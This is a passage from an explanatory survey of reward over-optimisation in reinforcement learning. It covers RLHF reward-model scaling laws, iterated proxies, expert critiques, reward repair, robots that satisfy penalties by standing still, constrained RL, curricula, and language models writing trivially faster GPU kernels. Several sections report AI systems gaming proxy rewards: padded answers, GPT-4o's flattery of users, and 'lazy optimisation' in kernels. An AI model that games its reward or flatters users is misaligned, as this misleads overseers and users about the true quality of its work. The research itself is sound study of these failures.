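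The comparisons used to train the reward model cover answers from an early version of the policy. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like them, and the reward model has to extrapolate. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then learns to pad its answers.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a "gold" model

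To find out when over-optimisation begins, researchers would have to keep asking people to judge the policy's latest answers, and they would need many judgements each time because the differences are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and then optimised answers against the proxies. Because the gold score was the target by definition, they could measure the target as often as they liked without asking people.

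They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence K. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(π_new/π_start), so it is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

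K = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives K = 5.9 for N = 1,000 and K = 10.0 for N = 60,000. The formulas for the gold score are simpler in terms of the square root, d = √K. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score over the starting model is

R(d) = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The first term is the benefit of choosing better answers, and the second is the damage from answers that the proxy overrates. The slope, a − 2bd, is zero at d = a/2b, where R reaches its peak of a²/4b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5, or K = 25, and the gain there is 2.5. By d = 10 the gain is back to zero.

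Reaching K = 25 by best-of-N would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so over-optimisation would never be a problem with a proxy this good. With b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers. Continuing to 60,000 answers would lower the gain to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

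For reinforcement learning they found a different form:

R(d) = d(a − b log d).

The second formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times that distance. The coefficients are fitted separately, so the same values of a and b mean different things in the two formulas. The second formula fails near d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N for the same gain, and over-optimisation also began further out. Builders therefore can't infer much about a safe distance for one method from a safe distance for the other.

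Larger reward models had a smaller b, so builders could optimise against them for longer. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model was no better than early stopping, which means ending training before the gold score falls. The penalty made the policy stop drifting sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

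They attribute the eventual fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. Random errors in the proxy would make the gains smaller than the proxy predicts, but under simple assumptions about the noise, these errors wouldn't turn gains into losses.

### What more comparison data buys

Gao and colleagues also found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the most that a policy can learn from them is which of those answers is best. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the average. A policy that stays within a divergence of K can't gain more than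 σ√(2K) either. Together these give

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, the builders are stopping before they have used everything the data can teach. If the logarithm is smaller, further optimisation cannot help. The formula describes a ceiling, so it doesn't predict how far the target falls when builders go on regardless.

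To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score.

This peak grew linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The advantage over log M was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies. The pattern also held, though with a looser fit, when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

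Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, or 4,000 times as many. If each comparison costs the same, more data soon becomes a poor way to improve a proxy that is already good. But more data does allow more optimisation. Since K is roughly log N − 1 and the useful K grows at most like log M, ten times as much data can justify up to ten times as many answers in best-of-N.

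Part of this growth may come from more varied prompts or more weight updates rather than from more comparisons. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, and training updated the reward model's weights once per 600. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and allowed one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 updates. Gao and colleagues had found that four passes over the same data didn't raise the gold score, whereas one pass over four times as much data did. This suggests that the number of updates isn't the main cause, though the variety of prompts could be.

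Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy. They approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers they had sampled. All the comparisons came from the starting model, so the results don't show how much it helps to collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

### Refreshing the proxy during training

Gao and colleagues had estimated that gain from their own formula. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If every round follows the same law, it contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

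R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Refreshing the proxy over k rounds therefore adds b·d·log k. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models: a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they generated answers to 1,000 instructions with the current policy, compared the answers using the gold model, and trained a new proxy. After one round, policies with a divergence above about 200 had negative gold scores. After four rounds, with each round's training restarted from the original model, the gold score stayed positive even at that divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after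 the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also quadrupled the amount of data. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons is a fairer test of refreshing, because the first round used the same amount. This version did somewhat worse than pooling but still much better than the first round. Fresh comparisons evidently help because they cover the kind of answers the policy moves towards.

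The most successful versions restarted the policy from the original model every round. When the policy continued from the previous round instead, it kept the earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This casts doubt on the formula of Gao and colleagues, which assumes that each round continues from the last and works as well as the first. Averaging the weights of the old and new policies helped, except in runs that had already badly over-optimised. Stopping in time is therefore important even if builders plan to replace the proxy.

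### Expert feedback in words

A comparison shows which answer was better, but not why. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had a strong language model, standing in for a scarce human specialist, write out its reasons. A weaker model served as both the policy and the proxy that graded it.

In the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each story or plan and scored it out of 100.

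As a ceiling, Ye and Benton trained the policies directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 expert gradings and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered. One group of methods left the proxy's weights alone and changed only its grading instructions:

1. The expert critiques some of the policy's latest work and turns its judgements into a rubric, a set of detailed grading instructions. The researchers generate 10 or 20 rubrics, test them against 800 to 960 expert gradings, and combine the three that agree best with the expert.
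2. The policy trains for 50 steps on the proxy's scores.
3. The expert grades about 100 new samples. If its average score has fallen by a standard deviation or more since the last check, training stops and the process returns to the first step. Otherwise the policy trains for another 50 steps.

The stopping point therefore comes from measuring the target directly on a small sample. In the story task, the policy writes 64 stories per step, or 3,200 between checks, so the expert grades about 3% as many stories as it would if it supplied the reward. Even so, most of the expert gradings went to checking for over-optimisation and choosing among rubrics.

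The other group of methods fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. These proxies were robust enough that Ye and Benton skipped the check and refreshed them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps. Each percentage in the table is the share of the possible gain that a method recovered.

| Proxy | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
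| Refreshed rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert gradings | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer gradings | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more gradings | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories, but nearly all the benefit came from the first one. For experiment plans, rubrics were no better than the instructions the proxy started with, probably because Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good grader. Fine-tuning was much more effective, but it needed thousands of gradings up front. With too few, it made the story proxy agree less with the expert.

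Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict the expert's scores alone, without the critiques. Trained on as much data as the largest fine-tuned version for stories, it was over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. They conclude that the critiques matter. However, this proxy gave its scores without first writing a critique, so the advantage of the proxies trained on critiques may partly come from reasoning before grading. More direct evidence comes from a further test, in which proxies that learned from the critiques without seeing the expert's scores did as well as those that learned from both.

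Refreshing the proxy also mattered. When Ye and Benton trained new story-writing policies from scratch, proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first-round proxy didn't. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from the starting model, but the later two agreed better after several hundred steps of training, when the stories had changed.

Agreement between the proxy and the expert on existing samples was useful for choosing between similar proxies, but a poor guide to when to stop training. In later rounds with rubrics, the proxy's scores were sometimes positively correlated with the expert's even while the policy's expert scores were falling. Measuring the correlation reliably also took about 1,000 gradings, ten times as many as checking the expert's average score.

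The evidence comes from two tasks with one or two runs per method, and over-optimisation began at very different points in otherwise identical runs. A human expert may also be less consistent than a language model, or harder for another language model to imitate.

### Repairing a reward that people wrote

Sometimes builders already have a reward function that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep it and learn only a correction:

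repaired reward = original reward + g,

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. They tested this outside language models, on four simulated tasks with known flaws in the reward. In a traffic task, the original reward was the average speed of the cars, so self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp and keep slower traffic off the highway. In a diabetes task, the reward gave priority to saving money on treatment, and the policy saved money at the expense of the patient's health.

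In each round, the researchers train a policy on the current reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human examples. They then use the preferences to update g. When the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, a penalty keeps g close to zero for both. When it ranks a pair wrongly, g can either raise the reward for the better behaviour or lower it for the worse one. The researchers favour lowering it, because raising it would teach the policy to copy the reference policy, which may itself be poor, instead of looking for something better.

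The preferences came from a simulated judge that knew the true reward, as in the experiments with gold models. Within the tested budgets, the repaired rewards produced policies at least as good as those from every competing method, usually with fewer preferences. Repair still worked with a random reference policy but failed with a random original reward, which contained nothing useful to repair.

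Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether the repaired rewards held up under longer training. They froze the rewards and trained new policies on them for more steps than during the repair. In the traffic task and a pandemic task, performance stayed the same or improved. In the diabetes task, new policies were close to optimal after the usual amount of training but deteriorated when training ran for substantially longer. The correction had only been tested against policies trained for a certain number of steps, and policies trained for longer apparently behaved in ways it didn't cover. The researchers advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. Builders who want to train for longer need to collect more feedback.

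### Targets that nobody can evaluate

All these methods rely on a judge that is right by definition. People's judgements can be wrong, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model can't capture this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update used a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept this tendency in check.

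The update looked good in tests before its release, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Users' approval had been part of the reward, so their approval in the test was weak evidence that the reward had worked. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

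*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case where nobody could safely make such a correction. It considers plans to have AI agents do the research that decides whether the next, more capable AI is safe. Some of this research, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Developers could train an agent on a proxy, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. But to validate the proxy, they would have to check that this training makes the agent better at designing new experiments, which they can't do unless they can judge those experiments.

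Rewarding the agents for human approval doesn't solve this, because approval is then just another proxy. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are mostly those that reviewers miss. The paper considers several replies:

- **Skills may carry over from tasks that a program can check.** Models trained largely on such tasks also write well, for instance. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing reliably, so the models could learn it from human feedback. It is therefore not an example of a skill that emerged without a usable reward.
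- **A theory could predict when training carries over.** Builders would then not need to evaluate the target at all. But no such theory exists yet.
- **People could judge the work in smaller pieces.** In a debate between two AIs, for example, a person might only have to decide one crucial point. Some of the pieces would still require difficult judgement, and combining them is also hard. Ten papers that all say a model is safe provide much less than ten papers' worth of evidence if they share a mistaken assumption.
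- **Science corrects its mistakes over time.** This works when someone can test a mistaken idea and survive the result. If the mistake leads to the release of a dangerous system, the correction may come too late.

None of the replies is enough at present, though the second and third describe research that could eventually succeed. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing such methods where the right answer is known. For example, non-experts could supervise a task that experts can evaluate, or agents could work on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. A method that fails these tests is probably not safe to rely on, but one that passes may still fail on problems nobody can check, because those harder problems may differ in ways that affect whether the method works.

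The objection doesn't apply to most uses of a proxy, because someone can usually evaluate the result with some effort or expense. But it affects how we interpret one of Ye and Benton's results. Their experiment plans improved according to Claude Opus 4.5, but the study didn't measure whether researchers would have learned more by carrying them out.

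## Robots that satisfy the penalties without doing the task

A robot that reaches its goal but jerks its joints or wastes power is of limited use, so builders usually add penalties for such behaviour to the task reward. A simulator can calculate every term exactly, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. Training can still produce a constraint-saturating policy, which satisfies the penalties without doing the task. For example, a robot can score almost perfectly on smoothness by barely moving.

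Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, studied rewards of the form

r = (1 − w)·r_task + w·r_behaviour,

where r_task measures success or progress, r_behaviour measures qualities such as smoothness or energy use, and w sets the balance. Suppose both terms run from 0 to 1 and w is 0.5.

| What the robot does | Task | Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
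| Makes a clumsy attempt | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Performs skilfully | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The reward is sensible because skilled movement scores highest, at 0.85, but an untrained robot can only stand still or move clumsily. Moving clumsily lowers its score by 0.15, so training makes it move less, which gives it fewer chances to discover skilled movement.

Whether the robot gets trapped depends on the weight w. Standing still scores w, a clumsy attempt scores 0.3 + 0.1w, and skilled performance scores 0.9 − 0.1w. Below w = 1/3, even a clumsy attempt beats standing still, so the robot keeps trying. Above about 0.82, standing still beats skilled performance too, and the builders have to change the reward. The robot is trapped only between these values, where it gets stuck standing still even though it could learn a policy that scores higher.

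The same thing happens with other penalties. *Trajectory First*, a 2025 paper on robots that learn varied solutions, greatly increased the collision penalty for a robot that had to press a button. With the standard method, the robot learned not to touch the button. A small bonus can have the same effect. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) got a reward for facing its target, and it sometimes stood still collecting it instead of driving to a good viewpoint.

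A simulated truck in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learned to crawl at an average of 2.39 metres per second. Its reward subtracted 1,000 euros for a collision, charged for electricity and the driver's time, and paid 2.78 euros for arriving. The truck ran out of time on 93.4% of trips and arrived on only 3.6%. Multiplying the payment for arrival by 10 didn't help, but multiplying it by 36 raised arrivals to 98.8%. The truck trained with that larger payment drove faster, crashed or left the road less often (0.8% of trips, down from 3%), and cost 3.58 euros per trip to run instead of 6.88. Crawling had saved electricity but cost far more in driver time.

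### Learning the task before the penalties

Freitag and colleagues avoid the trap with a reward curriculum in two stages:

1. The robot trains on the task term alone, with w = 0.
2. The program waits until the task reward stops rising. It fits a line to recent results and checks that the slope stays close to zero. The average must also be more than 1.5 times that of a random policy, because the curve is flat before learning begins too.
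3. The program raises w steadily to its final value over 200,000 steps, and the robot then continues training on the full reward.

By the time the penalties are introduced, standing still would lower the robot's reward. If it has learned to do the task with a score of 0.9 but does it wastefully, with a behaviour score of 0.4, its reward is 0.65 at w = 0.5. Standing still would earn 0.50, so the robot can improve its behaviour without giving up the task.

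Changing the reward would normally make old training data misleading. Freitag and colleagues used two algorithms, SAC and TD3, which learn from a store of past experience called a replay buffer. They recorded the task and behaviour rewards separately and recalculated the total with the current w whenever training reused a step. A step with a task reward of 0.6 and a behaviour reward of 0.2 has a total reward of 0.6 in the first stage and 0.4 once w reaches 0.5. This relabelling doesn't work for algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, which need fresh data from the current policy.

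The group compared the curriculum with training on the full reward from the start. They ran all the tests in simulation, with three runs per setting, and kept the curriculum settings the same throughout.

| Benchmark | Behaviour penalised | w | Measure | Full reward from the start | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite, 12 tasks | Large actions | 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
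| Mobile robot | Acceleration, wrong speed, leaving the path | Average of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| ManiSkill3, 4 robot-arm tasks | Jerk, effort, abrupt commands | 0.25 | Success | 62.1% | 97.6% |

The gains in total reward came from a few tasks. In "finger spin", where a simulated finger has to keep an object spinning, SAC scored 0.44 with the full reward from the start and 0.83 with the curriculum. We recalculated the total gain across the 12 Control Suite tasks from the results for each task, and finger spin alone accounts for more than half of it. On ManiSkill3, essentially all of the gain comes from one task, pulling a cube with a tool. We'd expect this if the curriculum mainly helps robots that would otherwise get stuck satisfying the penalties without doing the task, since that doesn't happen in every task.

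On ManiSkill3, the curriculum still had the higher success rate at w = 0.5, but at 0.75 both methods had success rates near zero, possibly because the full reward no longer favoured doing the task. The mobile robot is a clearer example. It gets 10 points for reaching its goal, and in one version these points were part of the task term, so w = 0.5 reduced them to 5 in the second stage. With SAC, collecting only the behaviour rewards then became the better policy, and the robot did worse at reaching its goal. The group fixed this by leaving the 10 points out of the weighting. Even if a curriculum gets a robot past a trap, it can't make the robot keep doing the task when the final reward is higher for not doing it.

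The exact timing of the switch mattered little. Switching after 500,000 or a million steps worked about as well as waiting for a plateau. Switching after 250,000 steps was worse but still clearly better than using the full reward from the start. Adding the penalties gradually rather than suddenly also made little difference.

The evidence for reusing old experience is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper calls this reuse critical for stability, but in a test on two tasks with two runs each, emptying the buffer at the switch mainly made results more variable, and final performance was similar. Resetting the networks instead caused only a temporary drop in performance. An earlier version of the method, described in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024), depended much more on keeping the trained networks. That version introduced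 the full penalties all at once, so a new network would have risked learning to satisfy them without doing the task. In the 2026 version, w starts near zero after the switch, which probably gives a new network time to relearn the task.

### When the total reward hides the failure

In some environments, training on the full reward from the start produced a higher total reward than the curriculum did. In "fish swim", TD3 averaged 0.51 without the curriculum and 0.38 with it. But a fish that does nothing gets about 0.50, so a score of 0.51 doesn't show that the fish can swim. (The published formula for the behaviour term has a maximum of 0, but the reported totals only make sense if not moving scores about 1.) According to Freitag and colleagues, most such cases occurred where task rewards were low and the robot was collecting behaviour rewards without learning the task. The mobile robot trained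 with TD3 also had a slightly higher total without the curriculum, because it made smaller movements and took longer over each trip, but it reached its goal no more often.

Separate curves for the task reward and the penalties show when a robot satisfies the penalties without doing the task. They also show one real loss for the curriculum, in "finger turn easy", where both its total reward and its task reward were lower.

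The total reward can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Across the Control Suite, it rose by only 0.053, from 0.637 to 0.690. Because w was 0.5, the average behaviour reward must have fallen from 0.855 to 0.786 while the task reward rose by 0.175. The robots became much better at their tasks but moved somewhat less economically. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends reward decomposition and testing on the final task throughout a curriculum.

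Even a measure of the task itself can mislead if it averages over too much. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a single training run in which a simulated humanoid was supposed to learn to lift one leg. The program made the exercise harder whenever the error in the joint angles, averaged over all joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The robot passed every check while keeping both feet on the ground. Its lifting hip missed the target by 59°, or 1.03 radians, but an error that large in one of ten joints for 30% of the motion adds only 1.03 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.03 radians to the average. Requiring the robot not to fall didn't help, since a robot with both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall. Bora recommends checking the largest error and whether the foot leaves the ground.

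### Safe agents that achieve little

Builders can't accept some outcomes at all, such as a robot hitting a person, so they may set a hard limit instead of choosing a penalty weight. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) studied methods for a limit of zero violations and found that several produced agents that were fairly safe but did almost nothing useful.

One of these methods, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), searches near the current policy for the most rewarding policy that meets the limit. If no nearby policy meets it, CPO enters a recovery phase, in which it ignores the task and reduces violations as fast as possible.

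Suppose a robot can enter a room or stay outside. Inside, one action is dangerous and the other completes the task safely. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. But an untrained robot often takes the dangerous one, so entering increases violations. Wagner and colleagues show that in a problem of this form, CPO never raises the probability of entering above its starting value. If the robot enters half the time at first, it can never get more than half the available reward.

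Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only part of the largest possible reduction in violations (75% in the main experiments), so the update can also improve the task reward. They proved that in problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version reaches the lowest possible level of violations and the highest reward available at that level.

The table shows three of their seven simulated tasks. "Reward" is the average reward when episodes with a violation count as zero, and "safe" is the share of episodes without a violation. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that also has a recovery phase.

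| Method | Car circle: reward | Safe | Hopper: reward | Safe | Car goal: reward | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | 880 | 100% | −0.73 | 82% |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 | 97% | 4.2 | 100% | −1.9 | 89% |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 860 | 100% | 1.4 | 66% |

Car circle is the clearest case, because all three methods were almost equally safe but only SB-TRPO did well at the task. CPO didn't have this problem with the hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit. On car goal, SB-TRPO earned more reward but was less safe, with violations in about a third of episodes. If every violation is a catastrophe, none of the three agents is acceptable, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards before deployment.

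Some methods adjust the penalty weight automatically, raising it when violations exceed a limit and lowering it when they fall below that limit. If the limit is zero, the weight can never fall, because there can't be fewer than zero violations. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15 for the older methods, safety got worse and rewards improved only modestly, if at all.

Language-model agents can become inactive in the same way. Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. When they trained agents with penalties but no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. Adding a task reward may not prevent this if the task is very hard. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the penalties alone determine the update, and the easiest way to avoid them is to do nothing.

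Li and Shi's remedy is to keep the task reward as the main source of learning, reward the agent for following rules as well as penalising it for breaking them, and include a few examples of good conduct at the start. They penalise specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, harmful actions per episode fell from 3.71 to 0.66, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. The success rate was about 10% with the penalties and 12% without them, a difference within the noise. The agent stayed active, but the benchmark was too hard to show whether the activity was useful.

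### A floor under task performance

Curricula change the reward over time. HEPO, a method introduced in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025), instead keeps all the rewards throughout training but requires a minimum level of task performance. It is for heuristic rewards, extra terms meant to guide a robot toward its task, such as a reward for moving its hand closer to a handle.

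HEPO trains two policies side by side. The first maximises only the heuristic reward H. The second maximises the task reward J plus H, on the condition that it does at least as well on J as the first. To enforce this condition, training gives the second policy the reward

(1 + α)·J + H,

and raises α when that policy is worse at the task than the first one. When it is better, α falls. Each policy collects half the data, and both learn from all of it.

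On 29 simulated robot tasks, HEPO had an average 62% chance of beating a policy trained only on the benchmarks' heuristic rewards. The advantage was modest, but experts had carefully tuned those rewards. HEPO helped much more with rewards that non-experts had written. Twelve graduate students each wrote a reward function for training a robot arm to open a cabinet. On a scale where PPO with the expert-written reward scores 1, HEPO averaged 0.94 with the students' rewards and PPO averaged 0.44. Potential-based shaping, a method that in theory leaves the best policy unchanged, scored 0.

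HEPO requires the second policy only to match or exceed the first policy's task performance, which limits its use against the standing-still trap. In the example at the start, a policy trained only on the behaviour term stands still and has J = 0. With α = 0, the second policy gets a reward of 1.0 for standing still and 0.7 for a clumsy attempt. The clumsy attempt would earn more only if α exceeded 1. But standing still matches the first policy's score of 0, which meets the requirement, so there is no reason to raise α. HEPO should therefore work better with rewards that help the robot do its task than with penalties that only restrain it.

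### Tightening a budget gradually

Sometimes a limit applies to a whole attempt, such as the energy a robot may use on one trip. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) studies a setting where the agent gets a reward only if it completes the task within its budget. Standing still earns nothing, so training doesn't favor it, but an untrained agent almost never gets a reward to learn from.

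The curriculum starts with a loose budget and tightens it as the agent improves. Each step sets the budget to the tightest value at which the current policy would still get at least half the maximum reward. The program can calculate this value from attempts it has already recorded, without running more.

They analysed an agent that turns left or right at each of H forks. Only the path with all left turns fits the final budget, so an agent that turns at random finds it once in 2ᴴ attempts on average. If the first budget allows every path that begins with a left turn, half of all attempts succeed and the agent quickly learns the first turn. It then learns the second turn under a tighter budget, and so on. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to H³ instead of 2ᴴ. For 20 forks, their formula gives about 12,400 attempts for a 95% chance of learning to turn left at least 90% of the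 time at every fork. An agent that turns at random would need about a million attempts on average to find the right path once. The example is unusually favourable, because each tighter budget adds only one new turn to learn.

The method also worked in grid worlds where the agent had to avoid lava, and on language models with a strict limit on answer length. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74% of school mathematics problems within the limit after training with the curriculum, compared with 61% after training on the final limit from the start. Both versions wrote extremely short answers, averaging about 3 and 5 tokens, so they differed in how often they were right. Training with no limit produced 91% correct answers, but none of those answers met the limit.

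### Evidence against curricula

Reward curricula have not always helped. *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* also tested a three-stage curriculum. The truck first learned to avoid crashes and limit driver costs, then also to save energy, and finally to reach its destination. It arrived on 73.5% of trips, compared with 73.25% when it trained on the full reward from the start.

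This is weak evidence against learning the task first, because the truck's curriculum added the arrival reward last. Both figures come from a version that divided the driver and energy costs by the distance travelled in each step, so that crawling no longer looked cheap. This change to the reward made a very large difference. Without it, the truck arrived on 7.15% of trips with the curriculum and 2.5% with no curriculum. Builders whose robot is stuck should therefore check the scale of its rewards before they design a curriculum.

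Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested the other kind of curriculum, which changes the order of the problems rather than the reward. They trained language models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, whose difficulty depends on the number of reasoning steps or characters in a puzzle. They compared random order with several schedules, including easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy, using the same number of updates for each. No schedule was consistently better than random order, whether the models trained with GRPO or on worked solutions. On the longest chains of arithmetic, for example, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 3% of problems before training, 27% after GRPO in random order and 28% after GRPO in easy-to-hard order.

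Mordig and colleagues caution that a curriculum might still speed up learning or help larger models. Their result also has limited relevance to robots trained with penalties. Training in random order includes easy problems from the start, and failing a hard problem doesn't reduce the reward for solving an easy one, but a penalty on movement lowers the reward for every clumsy attempt.

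## GPU programs that are correct but hardly faster

A language model trained to speed up programs can return one that is correct but takes almost as long as the original, much as a robot can avoid penalties by standing still.

A kernel is a program that runs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Developers usually start from a reference version written in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The reference already gives the right results, so the objective is a new kernel that matches them and runs faster. The speedup is the reference's running time divided by the new kernel's.

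Fusion is a common way to save time. PyTorch normally runs each operation separately, writes the result to memory and reads it back for the next operation. A fused kernel combines several operations and skips most of those reads and writes.

*KernelBench* (2025) provides the standard test, with 250 problems in three levels: single operations, short sequences that suit fusion, and larger parts of neural networks. It also introduced the usual measure, Fast@p, which is the share of programs that are correct and at least p times as fast as the reference. Suppose a model writes ten programs. Two are wrong, five run at 1.05 times the reference's speed, and three run at 1.3 times. Fast@1 is then 80% and Fast@1.2 is 30%. A program that changes almost nothing can count towards Fast@1, so the gap between the two figures shows how many speedups are trivial.

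### Where training stalled

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write GPU kernels in Triton, a Python-like language. The models first learned to imitate 8,000 sessions in which GPT-5 wrote and revised kernels, then went through reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. For each problem, the model made 16 attempts of up to three turns each and received test results and timings between turns.

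During training, the 8-billion-parameter model's Fast@1 on Level 2 kept rising, but its Fast@1.2 flattened after about 100 steps. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left everything else to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation.

They found a similar gap in an earlier model, AutoTriton, which reached 30.6% on Fast@1 and 9.2% on Fast@1.2. But AutoTriton's training rewarded only correctness, so its low second figure doesn't show that a reward for speed fails. The curves from *Dr. Kernel* are better evidence, because its reward did include speed:

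R = C + C × speedup,

where C is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, and the speedup counts up to a maximum of 3.

A trivial rewrite that runs at the reference's speed earns a reward of 2 if it works, or 1.9 on average if it works 95% of the time. A rewrite that is 1.5 times as fast earns 2.5 if it works, so it has a higher average reward only if it works more than 1.9/2.5 = 76% of the time. The required success rate is 63% for a program twice as fast as the reference, but 86% for one 1.2 times as fast. Attempting the modest speedups that Fast@1.2 is meant to detect is therefore hard to justify unless the model is already very reliable.

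Some operations are also hard for a model to speed up at all. Liu and colleagues' model tried to write its own convolution but couldn't match the highly tuned code that GPU makers supply, so it focused on fusing the operations around the convolution.

### Finding the cause with a profiler

Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training. The software that generates a model's answers and the software that updates its weights can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, and the errors can build up. Liu and colleagues discarded samples where the probabilities differed by more than 0.1% on average. This made training smoother, but Fast@1.2 still stopped rising at about the same level.

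They then used a profiler, a tool that measures how long each part of a program takes. In a lazy program, the model's own kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time, so even if it had taken no time, the program would have been only 0.014% quicker. In a program with better fusion, the model's kernels accounted for 86.15%.

The group added this share, the profiling ratio PR, to the reward for correct programs:

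R = C × (1 + speedup + PR).

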